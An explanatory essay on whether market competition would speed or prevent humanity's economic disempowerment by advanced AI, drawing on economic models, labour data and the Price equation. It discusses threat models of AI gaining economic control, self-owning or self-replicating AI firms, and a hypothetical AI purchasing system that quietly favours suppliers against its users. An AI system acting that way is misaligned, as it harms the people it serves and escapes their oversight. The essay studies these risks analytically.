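# Can market selection prevent the economic disempowerment of humans by advanced AI?

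## What are economic disempowerment and market selection?

Economic disempowerment means people losing their influence over what the economy produces and for whom. Researchers discuss it mostly as a possible effect of artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that once AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, competition will pull the economy away from human interests, even if no AI system seeks power. Market selection is the change in a population of firms, investors or AI systems as some grow and others shrink or close. It is disputed whether market selection would speed up disempowerment or guard against it, and the dispute is hard to follow when "competition", "incentives" and "selection" are treated as the same thing.

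### Economic disempowerment

People currently shape the economy as both workers and consumers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), and pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures to show that the economy is mainly a system of people producing things for other people. People sometimes steer it deliberately, by boycotting a company, going on strike or giving to a cause, but most of their influence is unintentional. A shop stocks coffee because its customers can pay for it, and most of them can pay because they earn wages. Owners also have influence because they can replace managers and move their savings elsewhere.

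Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of control shrinks, though they may grow richer. Suppose people direct $90 of the $100 an economy produces. If output grows to $1,000 and they direct $200 of it, they control more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues think people might overlook this shift because the period could look like a boom by the usual statistics.

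In absolute disempowerment, people also struggle to meet their needs. If a household's income doubles while AI businesses bidding for the same land and energy drive food and electricity prices up fivefold, the household can buy only two-fifths as much food and electricity as before. Some goods might still be cheap. Kulveit and colleagues mention that entertainment in virtual worlds could be abundant while necessities become unaffordable.

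Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper when it appeared in January 2025, noted that the aristocracy lost relative influence as a result of the industrial revolution, and that most people do not consider this change bad. The comparison is limited because the aristocrats' influence passed to other people. Kulveit and colleagues hold that humanity would lose something enormous if it could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, even if people lived comfortably. That is a value judgement, and one can ask whether markets would prevent the loss without deciding whether the judgement is right.

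Economic disempowerment is different from unemployment. A pensioner who lives on dividends has no job but still influences the economy as a buyer and an owner. The researcher Tom Davidson applies this point to the whole economy in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes in reply to the paper. He argues that people will still own capital if human labour loses its value, and that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will come from capital and go to people. Conversely, everyone could have a job and still be disempowered if wages had fallen to 2% of output and nobody but the workers cared how they spent them.

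Inequality among people is also distinct from the disempowerment of humanity as a whole. If a thousand shareholders owned everything and got what they wanted from it, humanity would have kept its influence, even though nearly every individual had lost theirs. Davidson thinks the loss of wages points strongly towards economic power gathering in few human hands, but not towards the disempowerment of everyone. In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on how states and companies might lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people, Drago and Laine (2025) likewise warn of the disempowerment of "the vast majority of humanity", which leaves room for a minority that keeps control.

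A violent takeover by AI differs from economic disempowerment in how it comes about. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) reserves the word "takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. He excludes cases in which people deploy AI in ever more settings until the world becomes too complex for them to understand or shape. He also divides disempowerment into three kinds: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build decent daily lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Absolute economic disempowerment is close to incapacitation brought about through prices, and relative economic disempowerment is a partial disenfranchisement. Neither requires domination, since an economy can stop serving people without anyone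 ordering them about.

Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control if the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people it works for want. Similarly, a client with a good lawyer makes fewer legal decisions but gets more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues are more cautious because they expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee.

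The disagreement affects how one would measure the loss. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of spending that no person supervises. All three could rise steeply while the owners still got exactly what they wanted. A more informative test is whether the economy would produce something different if people came to want something different.

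### Market selection

Selection requires the members of a population to vary in some trait. Their growth must correlate with that trait, and the trait must persist, so that a firm that has it this year will probably have it next year.

Imagine a hundred firms of equal size, half of which require a human to approve every purchase. Those firms grow by 3% a year, while the others grow by 5% because their orders go out sooner. The firms that require approval start with 50% of the group's business, but their share falls to 45% after ten years and 28% after fifty, even though no firm has changed its policy and perhaps nobody has noticed the trend.

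The process stops if any one of the conditions is missing. If all hundred firms have the rule, selection has no difference between them to act on. If firms with and without the rule grow equally fast on average, the rule's share changes only by chance. If every firm tosses a coin each January to decide whether to have the rule that year, its growth last year does not predict how it will purchase next year, so no trend builds up.

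However, a trait can become more or less common without itself affecting growth. If the approval rule costs nothing, but the firms without it happen to have cheaper electricity, those firms will grow faster and the rule will become less common. In the same way, a trait that is bad for people could spread because the firms that have it also have another trait that customers like.

Selection makes whatever grows faster more common, but that need not be an improvement in any other sense. It also uses up the variety it works on. Once the last firm with the approval rule closes, selection on that rule stops until someone tries the rule again.

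So the three conditions don't determine whether people gain or lose. That depends on what makes a firm or an AI system grow, which people may decide themselves, much as breeders choose which traits to favour in dogs. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that intelligent people who plan ahead do the selecting among AI systems, and that these people may want docility and obedience. They therefore think that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish machines. But they agree that AI systems that reproduce without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

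### Incentives and adaptation

An incentive is a reward or penalty that gives someone a reason to act in a certain way, whether or not they do. Adaptation is change within a firm or person through foresight, imitation or learning, without driving anyone out of the market. Both can produce results that are easy to mistake for those of selection.

Suppose the approval rule has disappeared from an industry. If the firms that kept it lost orders to quicker rivals until they closed, the cause was selection. If managers instead copied a rival that had saved money by dropping the rule, every firm survived and the change happened within firms, by adaptation. Investors may also have created an incentive by announcing, before any firm had lost a sale, that they would fund only firms without the rule. Managers who then dropped it were adapting by foresight.

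The investor case becomes selection if some managers refuse and the investors do move their money, because the firms that complied then expand while the others shrink. If the investors were bluffing, the managers who refused lose nothing. Those managers had an incentive to comply, but it changed nothing at their firms.

An accounting identity, a form of the equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the two kinds of change. Let *w* be a firm's share of the industry's business and *z* the fraction of its purchases that a person approves, and let a prime mark the later values. The change in the industry's average is then

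change in average *z* = Σ (*w*′ − *w*) *z* + Σ *w*′ (*z*′ − *z*)

where Σ means adding up over all firms. The left-hand sum is selection: shares move while each firm's practice stays at its old value. The right-hand sum is adaptation: practices change while shares stay at their new values.

Take two firms with half the market each. One has a person approve everything and the other nothing, so the average is 50%. A year later the approving firm has 45% of the market and has also lifted the rule for a third of its purchases. The average is now 30%. Selection accounts for 5 of the 20 points lost, and adaptation for the other 15. (For simplicity, each firm's purchases are in proportion to its size, and no firm enters or leaves.)

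In real firms, learning and selection work together. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes many systems as having two levels, in which a slow and wasteful outer test, such as bankruptcy or death, constrains a faster inner learning process that may be misguided. Managers learn from month to month, and bankruptcy removes some of those who learn the wrong thing. A low rate of business failure is therefore poor evidence that firms can ignore economic incentives, because failures would also be rare if managers took the threat of bankruptcy seriously and adapted in time.

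### Two objections that pull apart

The human-demand objection is that market selection protects people as long as they hold the money, because firms and AI systems that fail to serve them will lose customers and capital to those that do.

The slow-selection objection is that market selection is too slow or weak for economic incentives to override what people want. A firm whose owners prefer to keep humans in charge can bear the cost and still be in business decades later.

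Both lines of thought appear in Davidson's notes. He expects AI behaviour that harms people to lose out where they can understand the harm, because people have the money and prefer AI systems that are good for them. He also doubts that the pressure to "compete viciously" is strong enough to outweigh political leaders' and company heads' self-interest in keeping control. Each claim is reasonable alone, but they fit together awkwardly because the human-demand objection depends on selection being strong and the slow-selection objection depends on it being weak.

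Consider an AI purchasing system that quietly favours certain suppliers, costing its users 1% of their spending. For the human-demand objection to hold, this loss must be large enough to make users switch systems or fall behind competitors, and the system's seller must shrink before the system spreads. But suppose that having a person approve every purchase also costs 1%. Competition strong enough to drive out the favouritism would then drive out human approval too, so firms could keep the approval rule indefinitely only in a market where the favouritism could also last.

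One can avoid the difficulty by arguing that selection is strong on some traits and weak on others. Perhaps harm to customers is usually large and visible while the cost of human oversight is small. Or a law might require every firm to keep the approval rule, so that firms would no longer differ on it and selection would act only on their other traits. But these arguments depend on particular costs and laws, and evidence that selection is strong or weak in general cannot support both objections at once.

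The human-demand objection requires strong selection, but it also requires that people keep their money and can tell which firms and systems serve them. If AI systems came to control a growing share of spending, strong selection would favour the firms that served those systems. The slow-selection objection requires not only that selection be slow, but also that adaptation not produce the same changes sooner.

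### What would count as prevention

Preventing economic disempowerment may mean that markets stop it, delay it, or limit whom it affects. Markets would stop it if people's share of control settled at some level, even one below today's. For example, if that share fell from 90% to 60% and then stayed at 60%, people would have suffered a relative loss, but their disempowerment would have stopped.

A delay alone does not change the outcome, so its value depends on how people use the time. Davidson is hopeful because a gradual loss of power lets people study the problem as it unfolds and respond with the help of powerful AI, which a sudden takeover might not. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible, and they think growing economic power would help companies shape the policy and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them. On that view, a delay is much less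 useful if people spend its early years waiting for clearer signs.

On its own, the human-demand objection supports only the weakest of the three, limiting whom disempowerment reaches, because human demand protects people in proportion to the money they hold. Davidson says that only a small fraction of people would own the capital that matters. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, in a world that has solved the technical problem of aligning AI, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, but if the guess is anywhere near right, selection could go on serving those who hold the money while most people had very little to spend.

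## Why might competition disempower people even if no AI seeks power?

People could lose economic influence through decisions that seem ordinary to whoever makes them. A firm buys a cheaper service, or a government comes to collect most of its tax from AI companies because that is where the income is. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such decisions could together disempower humanity without any AI system seeking power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine make a related argument about the incentives of governments and large companies. Together, the two arguments rest on five premises:

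1. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work in nearly all tasks.
2. Organisations that use AI in place of people gain on those that do not.
3. Economies and states have served people largely because they needed them.
4. When that need ends, the incentive to serve people ends too.
5. People's ownership, spending and votes do not make up for the loss.

The premises about need concern only incentives, so a government or firm could keep serving people without necessarily shrinking. Selection occurs when some organisations grow relative to others.

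Researchers who take the argument seriously disagree about how likely the outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar danger, in which AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. But he treats it as a tail risk (an unlikely but severe outcome) and thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom.

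### AI as a substitute for human work

Earlier technologies either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into work that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could also do the work that people would move into. For example, a person has to decide which sums are worth doing on a calculator, but AI systems increasingly make that kind of decision as well as doing the sums.

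AI must also be cheap enough to use. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. They add that a company can hire a star researcher only once but could run as many copies of an AI researcher as it could afford computers for.

### Wages when AI can do all work

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, must either expand or become infinitely valuable for output to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows, without its price rising excessively.

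AI eventually does all the bottleneck work in this model, though people may do some of it too. If all work is bottleneck work, then in the long run

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the amount of compute it would take to replicate everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Total wages are *A* × *H*, so labour's share of output is *H* / (*Q* + *H*).

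Wages stay above zero because compute is scarce. If AI would need five units of compute to do an hour of someone's work, employing that person frees those units for other uses. An employer will therefore pay up to what the five units are worth, but no more, however rich the economy becomes. Suppose AI would need 100 units of compute to do all the work people do, and each unit produces $1 of output. With 100 units of compute, output is $200 and workers receive half of it. With 9,900 units, output is $10,000 and workers still receive $100, which is 1% of output.

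This result concerns the long run. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 today and might eventually reach 10^54. On those figures, today's computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replicating a person's work takes as much computation as a brain performs, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. But at 10^54 operations per second, labour's share of income would be practically zero.

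Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not keep people in bottleneck work, which growth depends on. Even if AI were better at everything, people could specialise in the work where they are least far behind, and trade with AI. But if only people maintained power lines while AI produced ever more of everything else, the shortage of maintenance would hold back growth, and the price of maintenance would rise until it was worth automating. People could keep supplementary work for good, but their wages would stay below the cost of having AI do it.

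In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AI, although some workers' wages can. To see why, suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. They would produce 1% of the old economy's output. If wages outside the zone had fallen below their old level, these workers would produce more inside it than they had added outside, so in an efficient market they would already have moved there.

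The argument fails if workers also need scarce resources. A zone without AI would have to outbid AI businesses for land and energy. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. He also shows that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could become poorer even as that total rises. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

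Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look more closely at the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. In their model, machines can do any task below a complexity threshold that rises over time, while people can do every task. Doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing enough of another.

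The table applies their production function to an imaginary economy with one unit of labour, where workers and machines are equally productive at the tasks both can do. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5.

| Tasks machines can do | Units of capital | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
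| 75% | 3 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 75% | 9 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 100% | 9 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 100% | 99 | 100.00 | 1.00 | 1% |

With three units of capital, the wage first rises with automation because the economy becomes more productive. It then falls to 1 when machines can do 75% of tasks, because there are just enough workers for the 25% that still require people, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Tripling the capital makes labour scarce again and raises the wage to 4. Once machines can do every task, more capital increases output but leaves the wage at 1.

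Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They simulate four versions of it:

- In "business as usual", some tasks always remain beyond machines, and wages rise forever. Output grows by about 2% a year, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise at first, but collapse before automation is complete.
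- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes only five years. Output grows about ten times as fast as in business as usual, but wages again collapse.
- In the remaining scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but many harder tasks remain. Wages recover once enough capital has built up.

The result therefore depends on whether enough work remains that only people do. Society could deliberately reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, could keep wages growing even when AI could do all work. Restrepo doubts that a preference for people would survive if AI were much better, and asks whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Drago and Laine accept that parents may want human teachers but doubt that anyone would have an incentive to fund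 the schools.

These wage falls do not require market selection. Korinek and Suh model a single representative firm, so there is no variation among firms for selection to act on. The firm uses labour or capital for each task, whichever is cheaper. If real firms respond to prices in this way, wages could collapse even if no firm went bankrupt, and slow selection would not protect workers.

### Evidence from jobs so far

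AI has not yet caused visible job losses across the economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in this sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

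Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving. Base pay has hardly adjusted. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers.

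It is unclear how much of this AI has caused. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the team's summary of its August update, lists several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the team leaves out technology firms and computer occupations.

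Other studies are also mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues that finds no widespread fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research cites other research that found less hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Both findings can be true, because hiring of young workers can fall while total employment holds steady. But as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains, several prominent studies examine how employment trends correlate with exposure to AI, and a correlation may have another cause.

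The fall in hiring resembles the first stage of Drago and Laine's April 2025 forecast, in which companies cut entry-level hiring before laying anyone off. It also fits a more ordinary technological change, in which some jobs shrink and others grow. The evidence therefore shows at most that AI has begun to replace some kinds of work, which is a much weaker claim than the premise that it will replace nearly all of them.

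The data also suggest that some of the change is adaptation. The gap is in the same direction when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for firm-wide shocks, so shrinking firms with many exposed young workers don't fully explain it. However, these estimates became more sensitive to the estimation method after improvements to the data.

### Pressure on firms to use AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would lead firms to use AI, and selection plays a different role in each. They expect AI to make faster and better business decisions, which might make firms with strict human oversight uncompetitive. Both this and their wider claim that those who resist AI will "eventually be displaced" are claims about selection. They also expect investors to prefer firms whose AI workforce can expand quickly, which leads to selection if investors actually move their money.

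Regulation is a third pressure. Employers must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for people, but they have few equivalent costs for AI. This gives every employer an incentive to switch to AI, even one with no competitors. Lastly, people and firms may stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to make obsolete. If many students avoid translation for this reason, the resulting shortage of translators gives firms another reason to use AI.

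Drago and Laine write that a company that keeps its junior staff will be "crushed by competition", but they mostly describe companies adapting. Managers try out an AI system, see the savings and recruit fewer graduates. Later, a recession or a bad quarter gives them a reason to announce layoffs. Eventually, a few firms may do best without any human employees, though Drago and Laine call this stage their most speculative.

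They also expect the few companies that replace everyone immediately to suffer, because early systems will have faults. Market selection could therefore work against firms that automate too soon as well as those that automate too late. They name several things that could slow the process, including regulation, unions, sceptical managers and a lack of pressure from rivals.

A firm can replace its workers with AI without giving up control. A haulage company could replace every driver while its owners still chose the routes and prices. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if firms also gain by letting AI make those decisions without close supervision. Evidence that AI is cheaper than a driver or an analyst does not show that they would, because an owner's occasional decisions might cost the firm very little.

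### Why organisations serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies have served people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and societies need human labour and thought to function. Even a government that never holds an election loses taxpayers, officials and soldiers if it neglects its people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

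Drago and Laine say that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits and can affect whether these institutions keep their power. Technology firms offer high salaries and free meals because they compete for employees. A government that taxes wages gains when schools make its citizens more productive. If AI did the work, companies and governments would lose these reasons to spend money on people.

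Drago and Laine compare the effect of advanced AI to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that relies on oil revenue does not need a productive population to tax. Drago and Laine think the incentive to keep people productive would be even weaker with AI, because an oil state still needs some people to extract the oil and run the government, and its oil may run out.

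But their own examples show that governments without this incentive behave very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

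Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its institutions, since it was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The comparison therefore supports the claim that governments have a reason to serve people they depend on, but not the stronger claim that governments will stop serving people once they no longer depend on them.

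Drago and Laine give other reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries. Moral and political ideas changed, and societies became rich enough to help the poor. AI could make helping people much cheaper. A government might then keep paying for hospitals out of habit or principle even if it gained nothing from healthy workers.

Competition between states could make this generosity harder to sustain. Drago and Laine suggest that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind others. This would count as selection among states only if such countries lost wealth or territory to less generous rivals.

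### Ownership, spending and votes

A fall in labour's share of income need not disempower humanity, since people can also own capital. Restrepo concludes only that most income would go to the owners of compute. He suggests that governments could redistribute this money as a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource and share the returns widely.

Drago and Laine expect human owners to gain power, while people with only their labour to sell lose it. Money cannot always buy talent today, because talented people are rare and may refuse the job, but with AI, owners could buy as much skilled work as they could afford. Consumer businesses would decline as their customers ran out of money, while AI companies, landlords and energy firms traded with one another. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually consist of such trade, with no human consumers involved.

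Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too. People might stay rich through ownership or redistribution while AI systems made more and more decisions about investment and suppliers, and some AI systems might effectively own themselves. People's relative influence would then shrink, and at the extreme nearly all economic activity could serve goals that have nothing to do with people. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI businesses paid more for the resources used to maintain the infrastructure and supply chains people depend on, so that markets stopped maintaining them.

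Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion about humanity as a whole depends on the owners losing control in this way, which cheap AI labour alone does not explain. The dispute therefore centres on whether people would keep their share of capital and whether firms would still respond to their spending.

### Feedback between the economy, culture and the state

Voting may not protect people's economic position, because Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence over the economy, culture or the state to weaken human influence over the others. If firms make large profits by replacing workers with AI, they can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that limit AI and on advertising that makes people more comfortable with it. This leads to more automation, and the government comes to depend on taxing AI profits instead of wages. It then has less reason to listen to voters, which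 makes the next round of lobbying easier. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence both policy and public attitudes.

Ideas and customs also undergo a form of selection. They spread from person to person, and those that badly harm a community tend to disappear when it fails. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this has limited how harmful a culture can become. If AI systems also created and passed on ideas, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed in it.

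Using one system to repair another can also create a new dependence. If AI eliminated most wages and the government paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. If the state stopped the payments, citizens could no longer put pressure on it by withholding their labour.

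However, the links between the three systems can either weaken or protect human influence. Wealth can fund lobbying against regulation, but voters can also pass laws on lobbying or tax AI companies before those companies dominate politics. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI revenue and faster, more robust democratic processes, though they warn that the more a rule costs firms, the stronger their incentive to evade it will be. They also doubt that one country could act alone, since the most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least influence.

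## What determines how fast selection works?

Kulveit and colleagues predict that those who resist AI will "eventually be displaced." This could take ten years or several centuries, depending mainly on how much faster their rivals grow. Luck, new firms and policy changes within firms also matter, and can slow selection or stop it.

### Growth advantage and time

Suppose one type of firm lets AI make purchases by itself, while the other requires a person to approve them. The AI-purchasing firms together do business worth *A*, which grows at a rate of *g* + *s* a year. The others do business worth *B*, which grows at *g*. The difference, *s*, is the growth advantage. After *t* years,

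*A* / *B* = (*A*₀ / *B*₀) × e^(*st*)

where *A*₀ and *B*₀ are the starting values and e is about 2.718. The shared growth rate *g* has cancelled out, so only the gap matters.

If *x* is the AI-purchasing firms' share of all business, then *A* / *B* equals *x* / (1 − *x*), which are the odds. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by *s* each year, and it follows that

d*x*/d*t* = *s* · *x*(1 − *x*)

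Biologists know this as the replicator equation. A type of firm that starts with 1% of the market, or odds of 1 to 99, reaches half of the market when e^(*st*) equals 99. This takes ln(99)/*s* years, or about 4.6/*s*. That is about 230 years if *s* is 2% a year and 23 years if *s* is 20%.

| Share reached, starting from 1% | Advantage of 2% a year | Advantage of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 years | 12 years |
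| 50% | 230 years | 23 years |
| 90% | 340 years | 34 years |
| 99% | 460 years | 46 years |

Selection is slowest when nearly every firm is of the same type, because *x*(1 − *x*) is then small. With an advantage of 2%, the AI-purchasing firms gain only 0.02 percentage points of the market in the first year and have only 7% of it after a century. When they reach 50%, they gain half a percentage point a year.

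Adaptation can replace selection in the slow early stage. If managers copied one another until AI-purchasing firms had 30% of the market, selection would need only 42 more years to raise that share to 50%, even if those firms' advantage were 2%.

A firm's growth advantage can differ from its cost advantage. Suppose using AI for purchasing saves a firm 1% of its sales, and its annual sales are twice its capital. The saving adds two percentage points to its annual return on capital. If the owners reinvest half of the return, the firm grows only one percentage point a year faster than firms without the saving. At that rate, firms like it would take 460 years to go from 1% of the market to half. They could grow faster by cutting prices or raising money from outside investors.

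### Luck, new firms and forgetting

Firms grow at different rates for many reasons besides how they make purchases. Suppose luck makes each firm's growth vary by 20 percentage points a year (one standard deviation), while AI purchasing raises growth by 2 points. If a firm that uses AI purchasing and one that doesn't start at the same size, the AI-purchasing firm has only a 59% chance of being larger after ten years. With a hundred firms of each type, most of the luck cancels out, and the AI-purchasing firms have about a 99% chance of being ahead as a group.

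With *n* equal firms of each type and a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected effect of selection exceeds the typical effect of luck after about 2*σ*² / (*ns*²) years. In this example, it takes 200 years with one firm of each type and two years with a hundred of each. Luck therefore matters most when a practice is new and few firms have it.

New firms can hold selection back if their founders keep choosing the old practice. Let *k* be the fraction of the industry's business that new firms take over each year, and *q* the fraction of that business that goes to firms with AI purchasing. Then

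d*x*/d*t* = *s* · *x*(1 − *x*) + *k*(*q* − *x*)

Suppose *q* stays at 1%. If the growth advantage is 2% and new firms take over 1% of the business each year, the AI-purchasing firms' share levels off at 51%. If new firms take over 3% each year, the share levels off at about 3%, because firms with the old practice arrive faster than selection can replace them. Even at that higher rate, a growth advantage of 20% would raise the share to 85%.

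Founders can also speed up the change. If new firms captured 3% of the industry each year, and half of that business went to AI-purchasing firms, they would add about 1.5 percentage points to the AI-purchasing share in the first year. That is over seventy times what selection would add at an advantage of 2%. The increase would come from the founders' foresight, and selection among existing firms could remain as slow as before.

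When firms abandon a practice, the effect is similar to the arrival of old-fashioned firms. A new chief executive might bring back human approval, for instance. If 5% of AI-purchasing firms brought it back each year and no firm switched the other way, AI purchasing would not spread with an advantage of 2%, and with an advantage of 20% it would spread to only 75% of the market. Selection alone can spread a practice only if firms abandon it at a rate below *s*, so an advantage of 2% a year is enough only if firms keep the practice for more than fifty years on average.

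### The Price equation

The replicator equation describes two fixed types of firm. The identity that separates selection from adaptation also covers traits that vary by degree and firms that change. The usual form of this identity, the Price equation, is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*v*, *z*) + E(*v* Δ*z*)

For a group of firms over one period, the symbols mean:

- *z* is a firm's trait at the start, such as the fraction of its purchases that AI makes without approval, and Δ*z* is the change in that firm's trait.
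- *z̄* is the average of the trait across the industry, with each firm counting in proportion to its size, and Δ*z̄* is the change in this average.
- *v* is a firm's relative growth, the factor by which it grew divided by the factor by which the industry grew. A firm with a *v* of 1.1 has increased its market share by a tenth.
- Cov is the covariance, the average of *v* × *z* minus the average of *v* times the average of *z*. It is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster.
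- E is an average across firms, again in proportion to their starting sizes.

The covariance is the selection term, and the other term covers changes within firms, including forgetting. If a trait is either present or absent, its variance is *x*(1 − *x*), and the covariance is this variance multiplied by the difference in relative growth between the two types. That is why *x*(1 − *x*) appears in the replicator equation. Selection slows when either the firms or their growth rates become more alike.

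Because *v* measures relative growth, selection does not favour a practice that helps every firm equally. Suppose one firm pays for an audit that restores public trust in its whole industry. All the firms gain customers, but only one paid for the audit, so auditing may become less common even though the industry needs it.

### Do corporations evolve?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the covariance term to argue that corporations barely evolve. He is responding to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. He thinks this claim overlooks how much pressure there is.

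His main reason is that corporations inherit little. Much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, who cannot be copied when it creates a spin-off. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection cannot build on anything that happened more than four generations ago.

DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore keep spreading for the 768 generations that Yudkowsky says this takes, and other genes that depend on it can then evolve. The replicator equation gives the same figure for a gene that spreads from one in 100,000 members of a population to all but one in 100,000.

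In biology, most beneficial mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. Yudkowsky puts the probability that one spreads through the whole population at about twice its advantage, so a gene with a 3% advantage disappears about 94% of the time. This rule may not hold for firms, but a better practice that begins in a single small company could also disappear by chance.

Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that burn out quickly. New stars do not copy the long-lived ones, so stars never develop complex features that help them last. Bankruptcy also provides little information about which designs work. A test that half of all firms fail provides one bit, and a test that 90% fail provides just over three. Since the complex features of a corporation take hundreds of bits to specify, Yudkowsky concludes that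 they come mainly from human intelligence.

In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) are more willing to apply Darwin's theory to firms. They argue that firms pass on routines, which are to an organisation what habits are to a person. Routines spread when employees change jobs or consultants bring in methods from elsewhere. They accept that routines are less durable than genes and are copied less accurately, and that too many copying errors would disrupt selection. But they think routines last long enough to count as a form of inheritance.

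Yudkowsky's conclusion is about complex adaptations, but people could lose influence through the spread of a simple practice. A reader of his essay similarly argued that a single step of selection could have dramatic results if a self-replicating machine lost the circuit that stops it from copying itself. Letting AI make purchases without approval is also a simple change. Managers can devise and adopt it themselves, so selection only has to make it more common.

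### Could AI-run firms evolve faster?

Yudkowsky lists seven conditions that would together make selection strong enough to produce complex adaptations. AI-run firms could meet some of these conditions better than human-run firms.

| Condition | Firms run by people | Firms run by AI |
|---|---|---|
| They replicate | Occasionally, through spin-offs | A parent firm could set up many subsidiaries with the same software |
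| Their traits vary substantially | Yes | Not among exact copies, but different AI systems may vary |
| Their rates of replication vary substantially | Yes, if growth counts as replication | Probably, since some would attract more customers and capital |
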